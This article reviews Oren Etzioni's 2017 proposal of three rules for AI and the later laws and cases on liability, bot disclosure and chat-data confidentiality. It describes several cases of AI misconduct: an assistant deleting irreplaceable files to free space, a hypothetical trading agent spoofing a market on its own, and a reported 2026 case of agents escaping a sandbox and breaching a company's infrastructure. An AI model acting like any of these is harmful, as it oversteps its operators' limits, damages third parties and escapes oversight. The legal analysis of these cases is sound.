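# Oren Etzioni's Three Rules for Regulating AI

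## What the 2017 op-ed proposed and how it was received

Oren Etzioni's three rules are a short proposal for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) that appeared in the New York Times on 1 September 2017. Etzioni, a computer scientist, was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, a research institute that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen had created. Etzioni (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that:

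1. an AI system must be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, meaning the person, company or public body that runs the system and on whose behalf it acts (the responsibility rule);
2. an AI system must clearly disclose that it is not human (the disclosure rule);
3. an AI system may not retain or disclose confidential information without explicit approval from the source of that information (the confidentiality rule).

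Etzioni called the rules "sound but far from complete" and offered them as a starting point for discussion. Legislatures have since passed laws on the same subjects, some of them much like his rules. Other people were making similar proposals at the time, so the resemblance does not show that any legislator took the idea from him.

### The occasion, and the trouble with "harm"

In July 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, urged the governors of the US states to regulate AI "before it's too late", calling it an existential threat to humanity. Etzioni thought Musk was confusing science with science fiction. He had already had this argument with the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote against him in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They argued that deploying an optimization process more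 intelligent than the people who specified its objectives could lead to catastrophe even if the machine never turned malevolent, because its behavior may be unpredictable and the results irreversible. Etzioni did not reopen that dispute in the op-ed. He acknowledged that researchers like himself had valid concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy, and asked what rules would address them.

Etzioni started from the "three laws of robotics" that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in 1942. The first law says a robot must not hurt people or stand by while they come to harm. The second says it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third says it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Etzioni found the laws elegant but ambiguous, because their meaning depends on what counts as harm.

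He illustrated the problem a month later in a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017) imagined telling an assistant such as Alexa to reduce his hard drive usage. The assistant deletes a dataset that he spent years assembling and never backed up, then a funding proposal and every copy of it, and reports that it has saved a lot of space. It has obeyed the order exactly, but it would need common sense to recognize that it has also done serious damage, and Etzioni said that no machine had even a modicum of common sense.

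Etzioni had been thinking about this difficulty since at least 1994, when he and Daniel Weld wrote "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)". He traced the disk-space story to that paper when he retold it in 2018, this time with an unsaved PhD thesis being destroyed. Although Etzioni is best known as a skeptic about AI risk, a 2014 forum post, *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, ranks the paper among the most-read mainstream AI papers on long-term safety. The story has the same structure as the worry that Dafoe and Russell described, since in both a system pursues the objective someone gave it and destroys something that person forgot to mention. Etzioni disagrees with them about scale, and about how soon machines will be powerful enough for the scale to matter.

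Today's language models have far more common sense than the assistants of 2017, which weakens part of the complaint. The rest still holds because people disagree about what counts as harm. Etzioni noted in 2018 that "Don't stab people" sounds clear until one thinks of vaccinating a child. His three rules avoid this problem by not asking the machine to judge harm. He worded them as duties of "an A.I. system", but in practice they fall on people and companies, and they concern conduct that a court can recognize: breaking a law, passing for human, or leaking a secret.

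### The reasons behind each rule

Etzioni meant the responsibility rule to cover private, corporate and government systems alike. He did not want AI to engage in cyberbullying, stock manipulation or terrorist threats, or the FBI to release systems that entrap people into crimes. He did not want autonomous vehicles to run red lights or AI weapons to violate treaties. These examples only extend existing law to a new tool. But he also asked for a change to the common law, so that nobody could escape liability by claiming that an AI system did something its operator "couldn't understand or anticipate". That is a much bigger request, because much of liability law depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen.

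Etzioni supported the disclosure rule with examples of bots, programs that hold increasingly sophisticated dialogue with people. In 2016 a bot named Jill Watson worked as a teaching assistant for an online course at Georgia Tech, and students thought it was human. He also cited @DeepDrumpf, a Twitter bot that impersonated Donald Trump for humor, and a fake video in which University of Washington researchers put Barack Obama's words onto footage of him discussing something else. Etzioni covered these examples with one sentence, but they call for different duties. Jill Watson is a clear case of a machine passing for a person in conversation, which a speaker's duty to identify itself would address. The Obama video doesn't converse with anyone, so a viewer would need a label on the recording instead.

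Etzioni based the confidentiality rule on the ability of AI systems to elicit, record and analyze information automatically. His examples were conversations within earshot of an Amazon Echo smart speaker, things a child might tell an "A.I. Barbie", and the floor maps that cleaning robots make. In the lecture he added that iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had apparently considered selling such maps to third parties, though it had not done so. He later described the rule as "a fairly radical departure" from US data policy that would need new legislation.

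Outside the numbered list, Etzioni also argues that nobody should weaponize AI and that any AI must have an "impregnable 'off switch'". He opposes slowing down AI research in the United States because countries like China would then overtake it. He wants governments to regulate the tangible impact of AI systems, such as the safety of autonomous vehicles, rather than the "amorphous and rapidly developing field" of AI itself.

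Some of these points conflict. Requiring an off switch in every AI system regulates how engineers build the technology, whatever its use, so it goes beyond regulating impacts. The argument from foreign competition also weighs against giving up AI weapons, and Etzioni was himself drawn to that conclusion. At Stevens he said he feared powerful AI weapons in the hands of rogue nations and terrorists more than in the hands of the US military, and that "we actually benefit from a healthy competition in this area". By the end of 2018 he was again saying, without qualification, "Don't weaponize AI".

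### From three rules to five

Soon after the op-ed, in the Stevens lecture on 4 October 2017, Etzioni added that AI should avoid bias, which he had left out of the op-ed partly for lack of space. He explained that machine learning systems generalize from examples, which usually come from the real world and contain its prejudices. If lenders have sometimes denied loans to people of a certain race, the system may turn that history into a rule and deny them more often than the lenders did.

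*Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main US computing society, printed a fuller version in December 2018. *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (Etzioni, 2018) set out five guidelines: no AI weapons, the three rules from the op-ed, and a rule that AI must not increase existing bias. The list no longer included the off switch. The bias rule is weaker than it sounds, since a lender's system that exactly reproduced past discrimination would comply.

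The responsibility rule also changed. The 2017 op-ed named only the human operator. The lecture added the manufacturer, and by 2018 the responsible party was "the owner, operator, or builder". Etzioni gave the example of his own driverless car. If it has an accident, he is immediately responsible, but if a technical defect contributed, the manufacturer shares responsibility in proportion to the defect. He trusted existing law to settle such cases.

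Etzioni also wanted existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, to apply the guidelines within their own fields, because a single new AI regulator would "probably be unworkable". If no agency covered a harmful application, society would have to spot it early and assign it to one. This is the least developed part of the plan, as Etzioni did not specify who would identify such applications.

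### Too much regulation, or too little

The first coverage was friendly and brief. Axios' *Three rules to regulate AI development* (2017) appeared the day after the op-ed. *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI* (2017), on the robotics news site Robohub, presented the rules as an update of Asimov's. The Community Voice, a Wichita newspaper, later reprinted the whole text. Some critics objected to individual rules, including Hibbard (2017) in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a letter about confidentiality that the Times did not print. Others replied from opposite sides on the broader question of how much government involvement AI needs.

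*Communications of the ACM* paired Etzioni's 2018 article with a counterpoint, *Regulators should allow the greatest space for AI innovation* (O'Sullivan and Thierer, 2018). It argued for "permissionless innovation", which lets people try out new technologies by default. The opposite policy, the precautionary principle, requires innovators to show first that a technology is safe. O'Sullivan and Thierer warned that a precautionary regime could deprive people of life-saving benefits because of "speculative fears of an uncertain future". They had made the case at greater length in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017), which said that problems that do develop "can be addressed later".

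In a blog post the same month, Technology Liberation Front's *Debating the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Adam Thierer described the alternative he preferred, which was "soft law" such as codes of conduct and best practices that companies, engineers and officials work out together. He also feared that incumbents would capture any central regulator. Around 1995, America Online, Prodigy, CompuServe and Microsoft seemed to dominate online services, and Thierer asked what those firms would have done if they could have turned to a Federal Internet Commission when new competitors appeared.

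Thierer remarked that he and Etzioni had more in common than readers might expect. Both thought it a serious mistake to regulate AI at the general-purpose level and wanted to look at particular applications. Neither wanted a new agency. They still disagreed about which interventions to make in each application and how to define "harm", the word that had led Etzioni to seek an alternative to Asimov's laws. The case for permissionless innovation is hardly an objection to Etzioni's responsibility rule, because a permissionless system relies on liability after the event to correct mistakes. It is a stronger objection to his disclosure and confidentiality rules, which bind every operator in advance, including those whose systems would never have hurt anyone.

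Earlier criticism from the other side concerned a different text, *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, which Oren Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, published in Issues in Science and Technology in the summer of 2017. They opposed limits on AI research and supported a pause in developing autonomous weapons. They also proposed "AI Guardians", oversight programs that would keep other AI systems within set limits, for instance by stopping a driverless car from learning to speed from the cars around it. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale and the Hastings Center, replied in the same publication's *Forum* (2017) that the essay gave a false impression that AI would need very little regulation. He wrote that learning systems were black boxes whose output could be biased and whose impact could be hard to control. He called existing governmental approaches "sadly inadequate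 for the task" and asked for standards, testing and an enforcement regime.

Wallach was not answering the op-ed, and some of his complaint does not apply to it. He wanted privacy and bias on the agenda, and Etzioni added both within months. His doubt about existing institutions still applies, because the 2018 article relies on them for everything. Like Thierer, Wallach expected industry standards to govern much of AI, but he wanted someone to enforce them.

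### Regulating applications or regulating development

In 2017 the view that AI research should be left alone was widely shared. Even Wallach agreed that fear of existential risk did not justify regulating development as a whole, though he wanted someone to monitor scientific discovery. The Etzionis cited a Stanford study panel's view that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", since AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one domain to another.

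By 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were making different proposals. In September, Choe reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* that Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. In November, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" outlined legislation for companies that build the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but most of these rules would take effect before there was an application to regulate.

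Etzioni's objection that nobody can define AI is much weaker here, because a law can target a handful of companies and their largest models without defining the field. The objection still applies when people use the term loosely. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The media call all of them "AI legislation", though they cover issues as different as deepfakes and rogue AI systems.

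A more serious problem is that the applications-only approach depended on what AI systems were like in 2017. The Etzionis wrote that AI systems, however smart, "have no goals or motivations of their own". At Stevens, Etzioni distinguished intelligence from autonomy. He said the Go-playing program AlphaGo was intelligent but could not even decide to play another game, while a computer virus was stupid but dangerous because it spread by itself. By that standard, AI agents should worry him, since they are intelligent and can carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, counted this among several containment failures that AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that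 summer.

The responsibility rule partly handles such a case. OpenAI ran the agents, so it is responsible for the break-in and can't use "my AI did it" as an excuse. But the rule assigns responsibility only after the harm is done. That may be enough when the damage is limited and someone can pay for it. If Dafoe and Russell are right that some damage could be irreversible, liability comes too late, and only rules on training and testing could prevent such damage. The choice between the two approaches seems to depend more on how bad accidents can get than on legal technique.

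Regulating development also has drawbacks, which critics in 2026 have described in terms similar to Etzioni's and Thierer's. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) objects to judging models before release by what they are capable of. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a presidential order of June 2026 that set up voluntary testing of advanced models but, on this account, worked as compulsory licensing within weeks. The administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but distrusts Amodei as its sponsor, because his company was winning the race it proposed to slow. These criticisms suggest that power over development is easy to misuse, but they do not restore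 the case that rules for applications are sufficient.

In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, Etzioni compared the warning signs of human-level AI to canaries in a coal mine. He expected ample time to design off switches and settle on red lines after the first warning sign appeared. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists several of these signs, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve. Language models have since mastered those sentences, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in American cities, so by his reasoning it is now time to design the off switches and settle on the red lines.

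In the autumn of 2026, Etzioni debated the physicist Max Tegmark, who is far more worried about AI than he is. Both had sounded optimistic in an earlier interview with the radio station KUOW, where Etzioni said he didn't think people should be afraid of AI. In *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, Etzioni (2026) reports that the two now agree that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves and that an AI system should have no more access than it needs. They disagree about whether the OpenAI breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error.

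Etzioni wrote in 2018 that government regulation was necessary, so his rejection of self-regulation is not a change of view. He also still disputes particular remedies. At Stevens he objected to Bill Gates's idea of a tax on robots because it would slow AI down, and *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (Etzioni, 2026) argues that two of Gates's three new proposals for dealing with AI's effect on jobs would fail. The principle of limited access is newer. It applies to agents in a laboratory as well as products on sale, so it affects development in a way that the three rules did not, although a company could follow it without slowing its research.

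## The first and third rules: responsibility and confidential information

### Two readings of the responsibility rule

The responsibility rule can mean that the operator is liable for whatever the AI system does, or that the system itself must act lawfully, so its designers have to build it that way. The op-ed supports both readings. Etzioni wanted an AI system to be "subject to the full gamut of laws" that apply to its operator, which sounds like a requirement on the system, but his remark that "My A.I. did it" should not excuse illegal behavior is about liability. By 2018, when he widened "operator" to "owner, operator, or builder", he was leaning toward liability. In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* he compared the excuse to a child telling a teacher that the dog ate the homework, and told the responsible party that "you bear the fault" if the AI hurts anyone.

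For most laws, the choice of reading hardly matters. A driverless car should stop at a red light, and if it doesn't, somebody should pay the fine. But the readings give different results when an offense depends on a state of mind, as it usually does with stock manipulation, one of the op-ed's examples.

Suppose an investment fund tells a trading agent to buy shares as cheaply as possible and lets it learn from its results. The agent has to buy 10,000 shares trading at $20.00. It first offers to sell 200,000 shares at $20.05. Other traders see a large seller and lower their prices, and the share price falls to $19.95. The agent buys its 10,000 shares, saving the fund $500, and cancels the sell orders. Nobody at the fund suggested this method or knew about it.

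Traders call this spoofing. US commodities law defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, and the older bans on manipulating share prices also generally require intent. The jury that convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015 had heard from the programmer he had asked to write the software, but the imaginary fund gave no instructions to spoof.

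On the liability reading, the agent's orders count as the fund's orders, but a prosecutor must still prove that somebody intended to cancel them, and no human did. Etzioni's proposed change to the common law would remove an excuse, but it would not establish the intent that the offense requires. The fund might owe damages for careless supervision and still not be guilty of spoofing. To convict it, a court would have to treat the agent's plan as the fund's intent, much as courts can attribute an employee's intent to a company. That would make people guilty of an offense they did not know was happening. It is also unclear whose intent it would be if one company built the agent and another ran it. A court could divide responsibility for damages between them, as Etzioni proposed for car accidents, but it could not divide guilt that way.

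The compliance reading applies the ban to the agent directly. The agent planned to cancel the orders, so it should not have placed them, and it should also refuse if a manager asks for them. This protects other traders before they lose money. But if the agent spoofs anyway, it can't be punished because it has no money or liberty to lose, so the compliance reading still requires a liable human or company behind the agent.

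### How far "my AI did it" still works as a defense

Air Canada tried a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction on 17 November. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

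Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

The outcome fits the liability reading, but the case was easy. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care but not an intent to mislead. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Air Canada also told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, so he never had to consider an answer that a careful company could not have anticipated. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a "low-level decision"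 that analyzed the problem rather superficially. The lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that the plaintiff blames, which roughly covers Etzioni's owners, operators and builders. According to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Krell, who wrote the bill, had in mind cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

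Etzioni also wanted to rule out the defense that nobody could have anticipated what the system did, but California has not done so. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) contained only a definition of AI and the ban on the autonomy defense when Krell introduced it in January 2025. The Senate amended the bill that September to clarify its effect on defenses and evidence. The enacted text, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and show that someone else shares the fault.

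Under AB 316, a company can't argue that the AI acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the AI to act that way. In many lawsuits the two arguments will be nearly the same. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law doesn't create a new duty, so a plaintiff who sues for negligence must still show a lack of ordinary care. It also covers only civil suits, so it would not help a prosecutor in the spoofing case.

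The foreseeability argument should get weaker with time, because companies can learn from each other's accidents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cites 2020 research for the concern that large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to overcome the controls against market manipulation. A fund that deploys a learning agent today would have trouble arguing that spoofing was unforeseeable.

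It is less clear whether the law should exclude the argument altogether, as Etzioni wanted. The company that deploys an unpredictable system chose the risk and profits from it, while the victim did neither. Allowing ignorance as a defense would also give companies less reason to find out how their systems behave. But excluding it would make a small shop liable for the unpredictable behavior of a chatbot that it bought from a large developer and cannot inspect. Etzioni's proposal seems easier to defend when applied to companies that build AI systems than to those that only use them.

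### Building agents that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues defend a version of the compliance reading in "Law-Following AI" (2025). As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes the proposal, developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The argument relies on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It assumes that these people have their own duty to obey the law and are accountable for breaking it. Otherwise, the people they represent could profit from harm done on their behalf.

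A human broker whose boss tells him to spoof the market can go to prison for obeying, so he has a reason to refuse. An AI agent faces no comparable penalty, and if it simply follows instructions, it will break any law its boss tells it to. Designing the agent to refuse restores a check that employers have always faced. With liability alone, the only deterrent is the boss's fear of getting caught.

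In their 1994 paper, Etzioni and Weld predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was some credible means of making them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the prediction and observes that it has not come true. If people will adopt agents whether or not they are safe, the market can't be relied on to produce law-abiding ones, so someone has to require agents to obey the law.

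The main objection is that legislators wrote the law for humans. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that many areas of law use concepts that don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems, such as intent and mens rea, the guilty state of mind that most serious crimes require. For example, spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Traders lawfully cancel orders all the time because prices move, so an agent can't comply just by never canceling. It has to distinguish canceling an order that was meant to be filled from placing an order only to cancel it.

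A developer could get around this with a rule that doesn't mention intent, such as one that lets the agent place an order only if having it filled would serve the agent's goal. The offer to sell 200,000 shares fails this test because the agent was trying to buy. Such a translation looks feasible for one offense, but someone would have to repeat it for every offense with a mental element, and some of the substitutes would forbid lawful conduct or allow unlawful conduct. A developer also can't be sure that an agent that refuses illegal orders in testing will keep refusing them once deployed. These problems are a reason to start with a few serious offenses and keep the operator liable in the meantime.

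### What the confidentiality rule would require

The confidentiality rule requires an AI system to get the source's explicit approval before it retains or discloses confidential information. The rule is hard to apply to an assistant that remembers its conversations, because people talk about each other. Suppose a woman tells her assistant that her brother has depression and asks how she can help him. The assistant stores this so that she won't have to explain it again next month.

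The "source" could be the sister, who told the assistant, or the brother, who told her. If it is the sister, her approval is enough, and the brother has no say over a record of his illness on a company's servers. If it is the brother, she needs his permission before the assistant may remember the problem, and asking for it would reveal that she had discussed him with a machine. Treating the sister as the source is workable but protects only the user. Treating the brother as the source protects the person with the most to lose, but would make the assistant nearly useless for personal advice.

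"Confidential" is also hard to define. A doctor has a legal duty to keep the diagnosis secret, but a sister usually doesn't, so the information would be confidential in one conversation and perhaps not in the other. Etzioni evidently meant something broader than legal secrecy, since he included the floor maps that cleaning robots make. But if everything people would rather keep private is confidential, an assistant would have to ask for approval several times in an ordinary conversation.

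A system has to hold a sentence for at least a few seconds to answer it, so "retain" presumably refers to what the system keeps afterwards. That includes the transcript, any summary the assistant writes for later use, and backup copies. It arguably also includes a model that the company has trained on the conversation, and nobody can simply delete one sentence from such a model. In 2018 Etzioni changed "explicit approval" to "explicit prior approval", which makes the rule stricter. A smart speaker in a living room would need a visitor's consent before it kept anything the visitor said.

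Etzioni conceded in 2018 that the third rule departed radically from US data policy. The United States had no general federal privacy law at the time, only separate laws for fields such as health and credit. Elsewhere, companies could largely keep the data they collected as long as they honored their own privacy policies, a default that Etzioni's rule would reverse.

In his letter to the Times, Hibbard considered this rule the most important of the three and called the other two "good as far as they go", but he thought this rule still missed the main danger. He argued that to get the benefits of AI, people will need it to know all about them and the people they deal with. They will therefore approve the collection of this information, which will also enable AI to manipulate them, as Facebook already used people's pages to target advertising. He wanted the rule to give people control over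 how their information is used. Because they can't control a use they don't know about, he concluded that AI systems must disclose their purpose and means.

Hibbard's point is strong because it applies even when everyone follows Etzioni's rule. The sister may be happy for her assistant to remember her brother's depression, but that doesn't mean she has agreed to let the company use this information to decide when to show her advertisements for therapy. Under Etzioni's wording, the company doesn't have to ask her as long as it never shares the information outside the company.

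### Alexa's recordings of children

In May 2023 the US Justice Department, on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sued Amazon over Alexa, the voice assistant in the Echo speakers that Etzioni had used as an example. The case relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the FTC's rule under it. Under them, companies need a parent's consent to collect personal data from children under 13, must delete the data if the parent asks, and may keep it only as long as reasonably necessary.

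The government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default. When parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it sometimes removed the audio but kept written transcripts. The FTC said the recordings were valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law and settled for a civil penalty of $25 million, less than half an hour of its 2022 sales. The order required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts along with certain recordings and location data, and barred it from using such data to train its algorithms.

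The children's law settles the question of the source by letting a parent decide for the child. It is stricter than Etzioni's rule in one respect, because a company may not keep a recording forever even with a parent's consent, whereas Etzioni would let a company keep information once it had approval. The transcripts confirm that "retain" has to cover copies in another form. The ban on training is a limit on use, which Hibbard had asked for.

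### The sale of Character.AI

A 2026 case raises the question of what "disclose" covers. Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters, many of which act as friends, partners or therapists. It stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its business, including the chats, up for sale.

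Users had some grounds for expecting confidentiality. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that when consumer groups tested a "therapist" character, it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company also stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration". But Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies found the policy "ambiguous" because parts of it suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories. The court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

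In November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed the day before, as its lead bidder at $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract, which required a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's assurances about privacy consents and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for afterwards.

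Forty-two attorneys general objected to the plan to auction Character AI users' private chats. They counted more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The chats included conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Duncan (2026) warned in an Oregon government release, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, that the buyer would not have to honor requests to delete data and could sell the chats again. California's attorney general argued that the company was using bankruptcy to sidestep consumer protection law.

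Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the data moves with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18, and their data, will not transfer. That exclusion answers part of the objection, but it can protect only users whom the company knows to be under 18. The company also describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but that description does not create a duty that users could enforce.

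Etzioni's rule would forbid the transfer unless each user explicitly approved it, but only if "an A.I. system" includes the company behind it, since executives and lawyers are passing on the chats rather than a chatbot. The company's argument about continuity has some force, because many users would probably be upset to lose years of conversation over a missed email. The company could still ask adults for permission and delete the chats of those who refuse or don't reply. That would lower the price, and creditors would bear the loss. Even then, the friends and relatives whom users discussed would have no say.

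Permission to transfer the chats would also leave open how they could be used later. Rijo (2026), in *What the therapist bot heard*, reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats. Jones would pause the sale of the AI models as well, until the court knows whether the company built them from data it had no right to collect or use.

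As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The judge can restrict or block the transfer of user data. But under the November contract, the approval order must not impose any obligation the buyer hasn't accepted, so strict privacy conditions could lead the buyer to withdraw.

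## The second rule: laws that make AI say it is not human

### An earlier proposal

Before Etzioni proposed his second rule, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), which proposed a law to stop people from mistaking AI systems for humans. *Communications of the ACM* published the essay in 2016, and Etzioni cited it in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* Walsh's title refers to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person. It also refers to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person carrying a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle.

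Under Walsh's law, designers should build an autonomous system so that nobody is likely to mistake it for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent. Walsh compared the design requirement to a 2004 California law that bans displaying toy guns in public unless they are clear or brightly colored, so that police officers don't mistake them for real ones. The identification requirement protects machines as well as people. If a buyer sends a bot to negotiate for a car, the dealer's bot must not pretend to be a human salesman.

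Etzioni kept only the duty to disclose, and he didn't specify when a system must do it or to whom. His rule would allow a machine to have a perfectly human voice as long as it disclosed that it was a machine, but Walsh would object to the voice. Etzioni also stated his rule without exceptions or an end date, while Walsh was more flexible. Walsh conceded that robots posing as humans might make better companions for the elderly, and that computer-written text, such as the Associated Press's earnings reports, was a gray area. He also thought society might repeal his proposed law once AI systems became normal.

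### Whether the op-ed influenced legislators

California passed the first US law on bot disclosure, Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001), a year after the op-ed. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, University of Washington legal scholars Lamo and Calo (2019) cited the op-ed as an example of public calls for bots to identify themselves and added, "Some regulators are heeding that call." Calo had made the same connection in BuzzFeed News while the bill was pending. These are the most direct statements linking the op-ed to a law, but they share an author, and neither names a legislator who had read Etzioni. "Heeding" may mean only that legislators did what some commentators had asked for.

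The legislative record points to other origins. *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, lists the children's advocacy group Common Sense Kids Action as the bill's source. It cites research on Twitter bots in the 2016 election and a New York Times investigation into the sale of fake followers, but not Etzioni. The group's parent organization, Common Sense Media, explained its support in *Common Sense Supports BOT Act to Identify Bot Accounts on Social Media* (2018), which mentions Russian election bots, scams and risks to children.

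The bill's author, State Senator Robert Hertzberg, also had a personal reason. He had introduced a bail reform bill, and he said that bail agents used hundreds of bots "to create the false impression that there were people against me", according to a New York Times report reprinted by BusinessMirror. According to the same report, Common Sense Media drafted SB 1001 with the Center for Humane Technology, a group of former technology company employees. Etzioni, whom the reporter interviewed as an outside expert, called the bill "groundbreaking legislation" but warned against putting "the wrong laws on the books". Nobody in the report credits him with the idea.

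In 2018, a New Jersey legislator proposed a bot bill that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) described as modeled on California's law, SB 1001. No comparable evidence ties Etzioni's op-ed to SB 1001. Etzioni may have made the idea more familiar, but the sponsors' worries about social media are enough to explain the California bill.

### California's bot law and the restaurant booking

In May 2018, while SB 1001 was before the legislature, Google presented Duplex, a voice system that phones a restaurant or hairdresser to make a booking. It said "um" and paused like a person, so the employee who answered was unlikely to know it was a machine. After an outcry, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. Etzioni's rule clearly forbids a similar bot from phoning a restaurant and reserving a table without saying that it is a machine.

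California's SB 1001 took effect on 1 July 2019. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, the law applies only when a person or company uses a bot to communicate online with someone in California and intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The purpose must also be to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

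The booking bot falls outside the law for two reasons. First, the definitions in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* limit "bot" to an automated online account, and "online" to public-facing websites and applications, which excludes an ordinary phone call. Lamo and Calo observed in 2019 that no proposed legislation had yet addressed AI assistants such as Duplex. Second, even if the bot booked through a chat window on the restaurant's website, it would deceive the staff only about what it was, not about the content of its message, because the diner really does want a table.

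California has a separate rule for automated phone calls, summarized in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). A human voice must introduce the call, ask whether the person consents to hear a prerecorded message, and say if the message uses an artificial voice. But the booking bot probably isn't playing a "prerecorded message", because it composes its replies during the conversation.

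SB 1001 has weak enforcement as well. It sets no penalty of its own and gives deceived people no right to sue under it, although Mondaq notes that regulators and plaintiffs may try to use California's unfair competition law. It also exempts service providers of online platforms, the companies best placed to find undisclosed bots.

Earlier drafts were closer to Etzioni's rule. In April 2018 the bill covered any bot used online with intent to mislead people, whether or not a sale or a vote was involved. Hertzberg agreed to an amendment that would presume this intent unless the user disclosed the bot. Failing to disclose it would then have been enough to break the law, at least unless the user proved they had not intended to mislead anyone. The draft also required platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors to let people report suspicious bots and to investigate within 72 hours.

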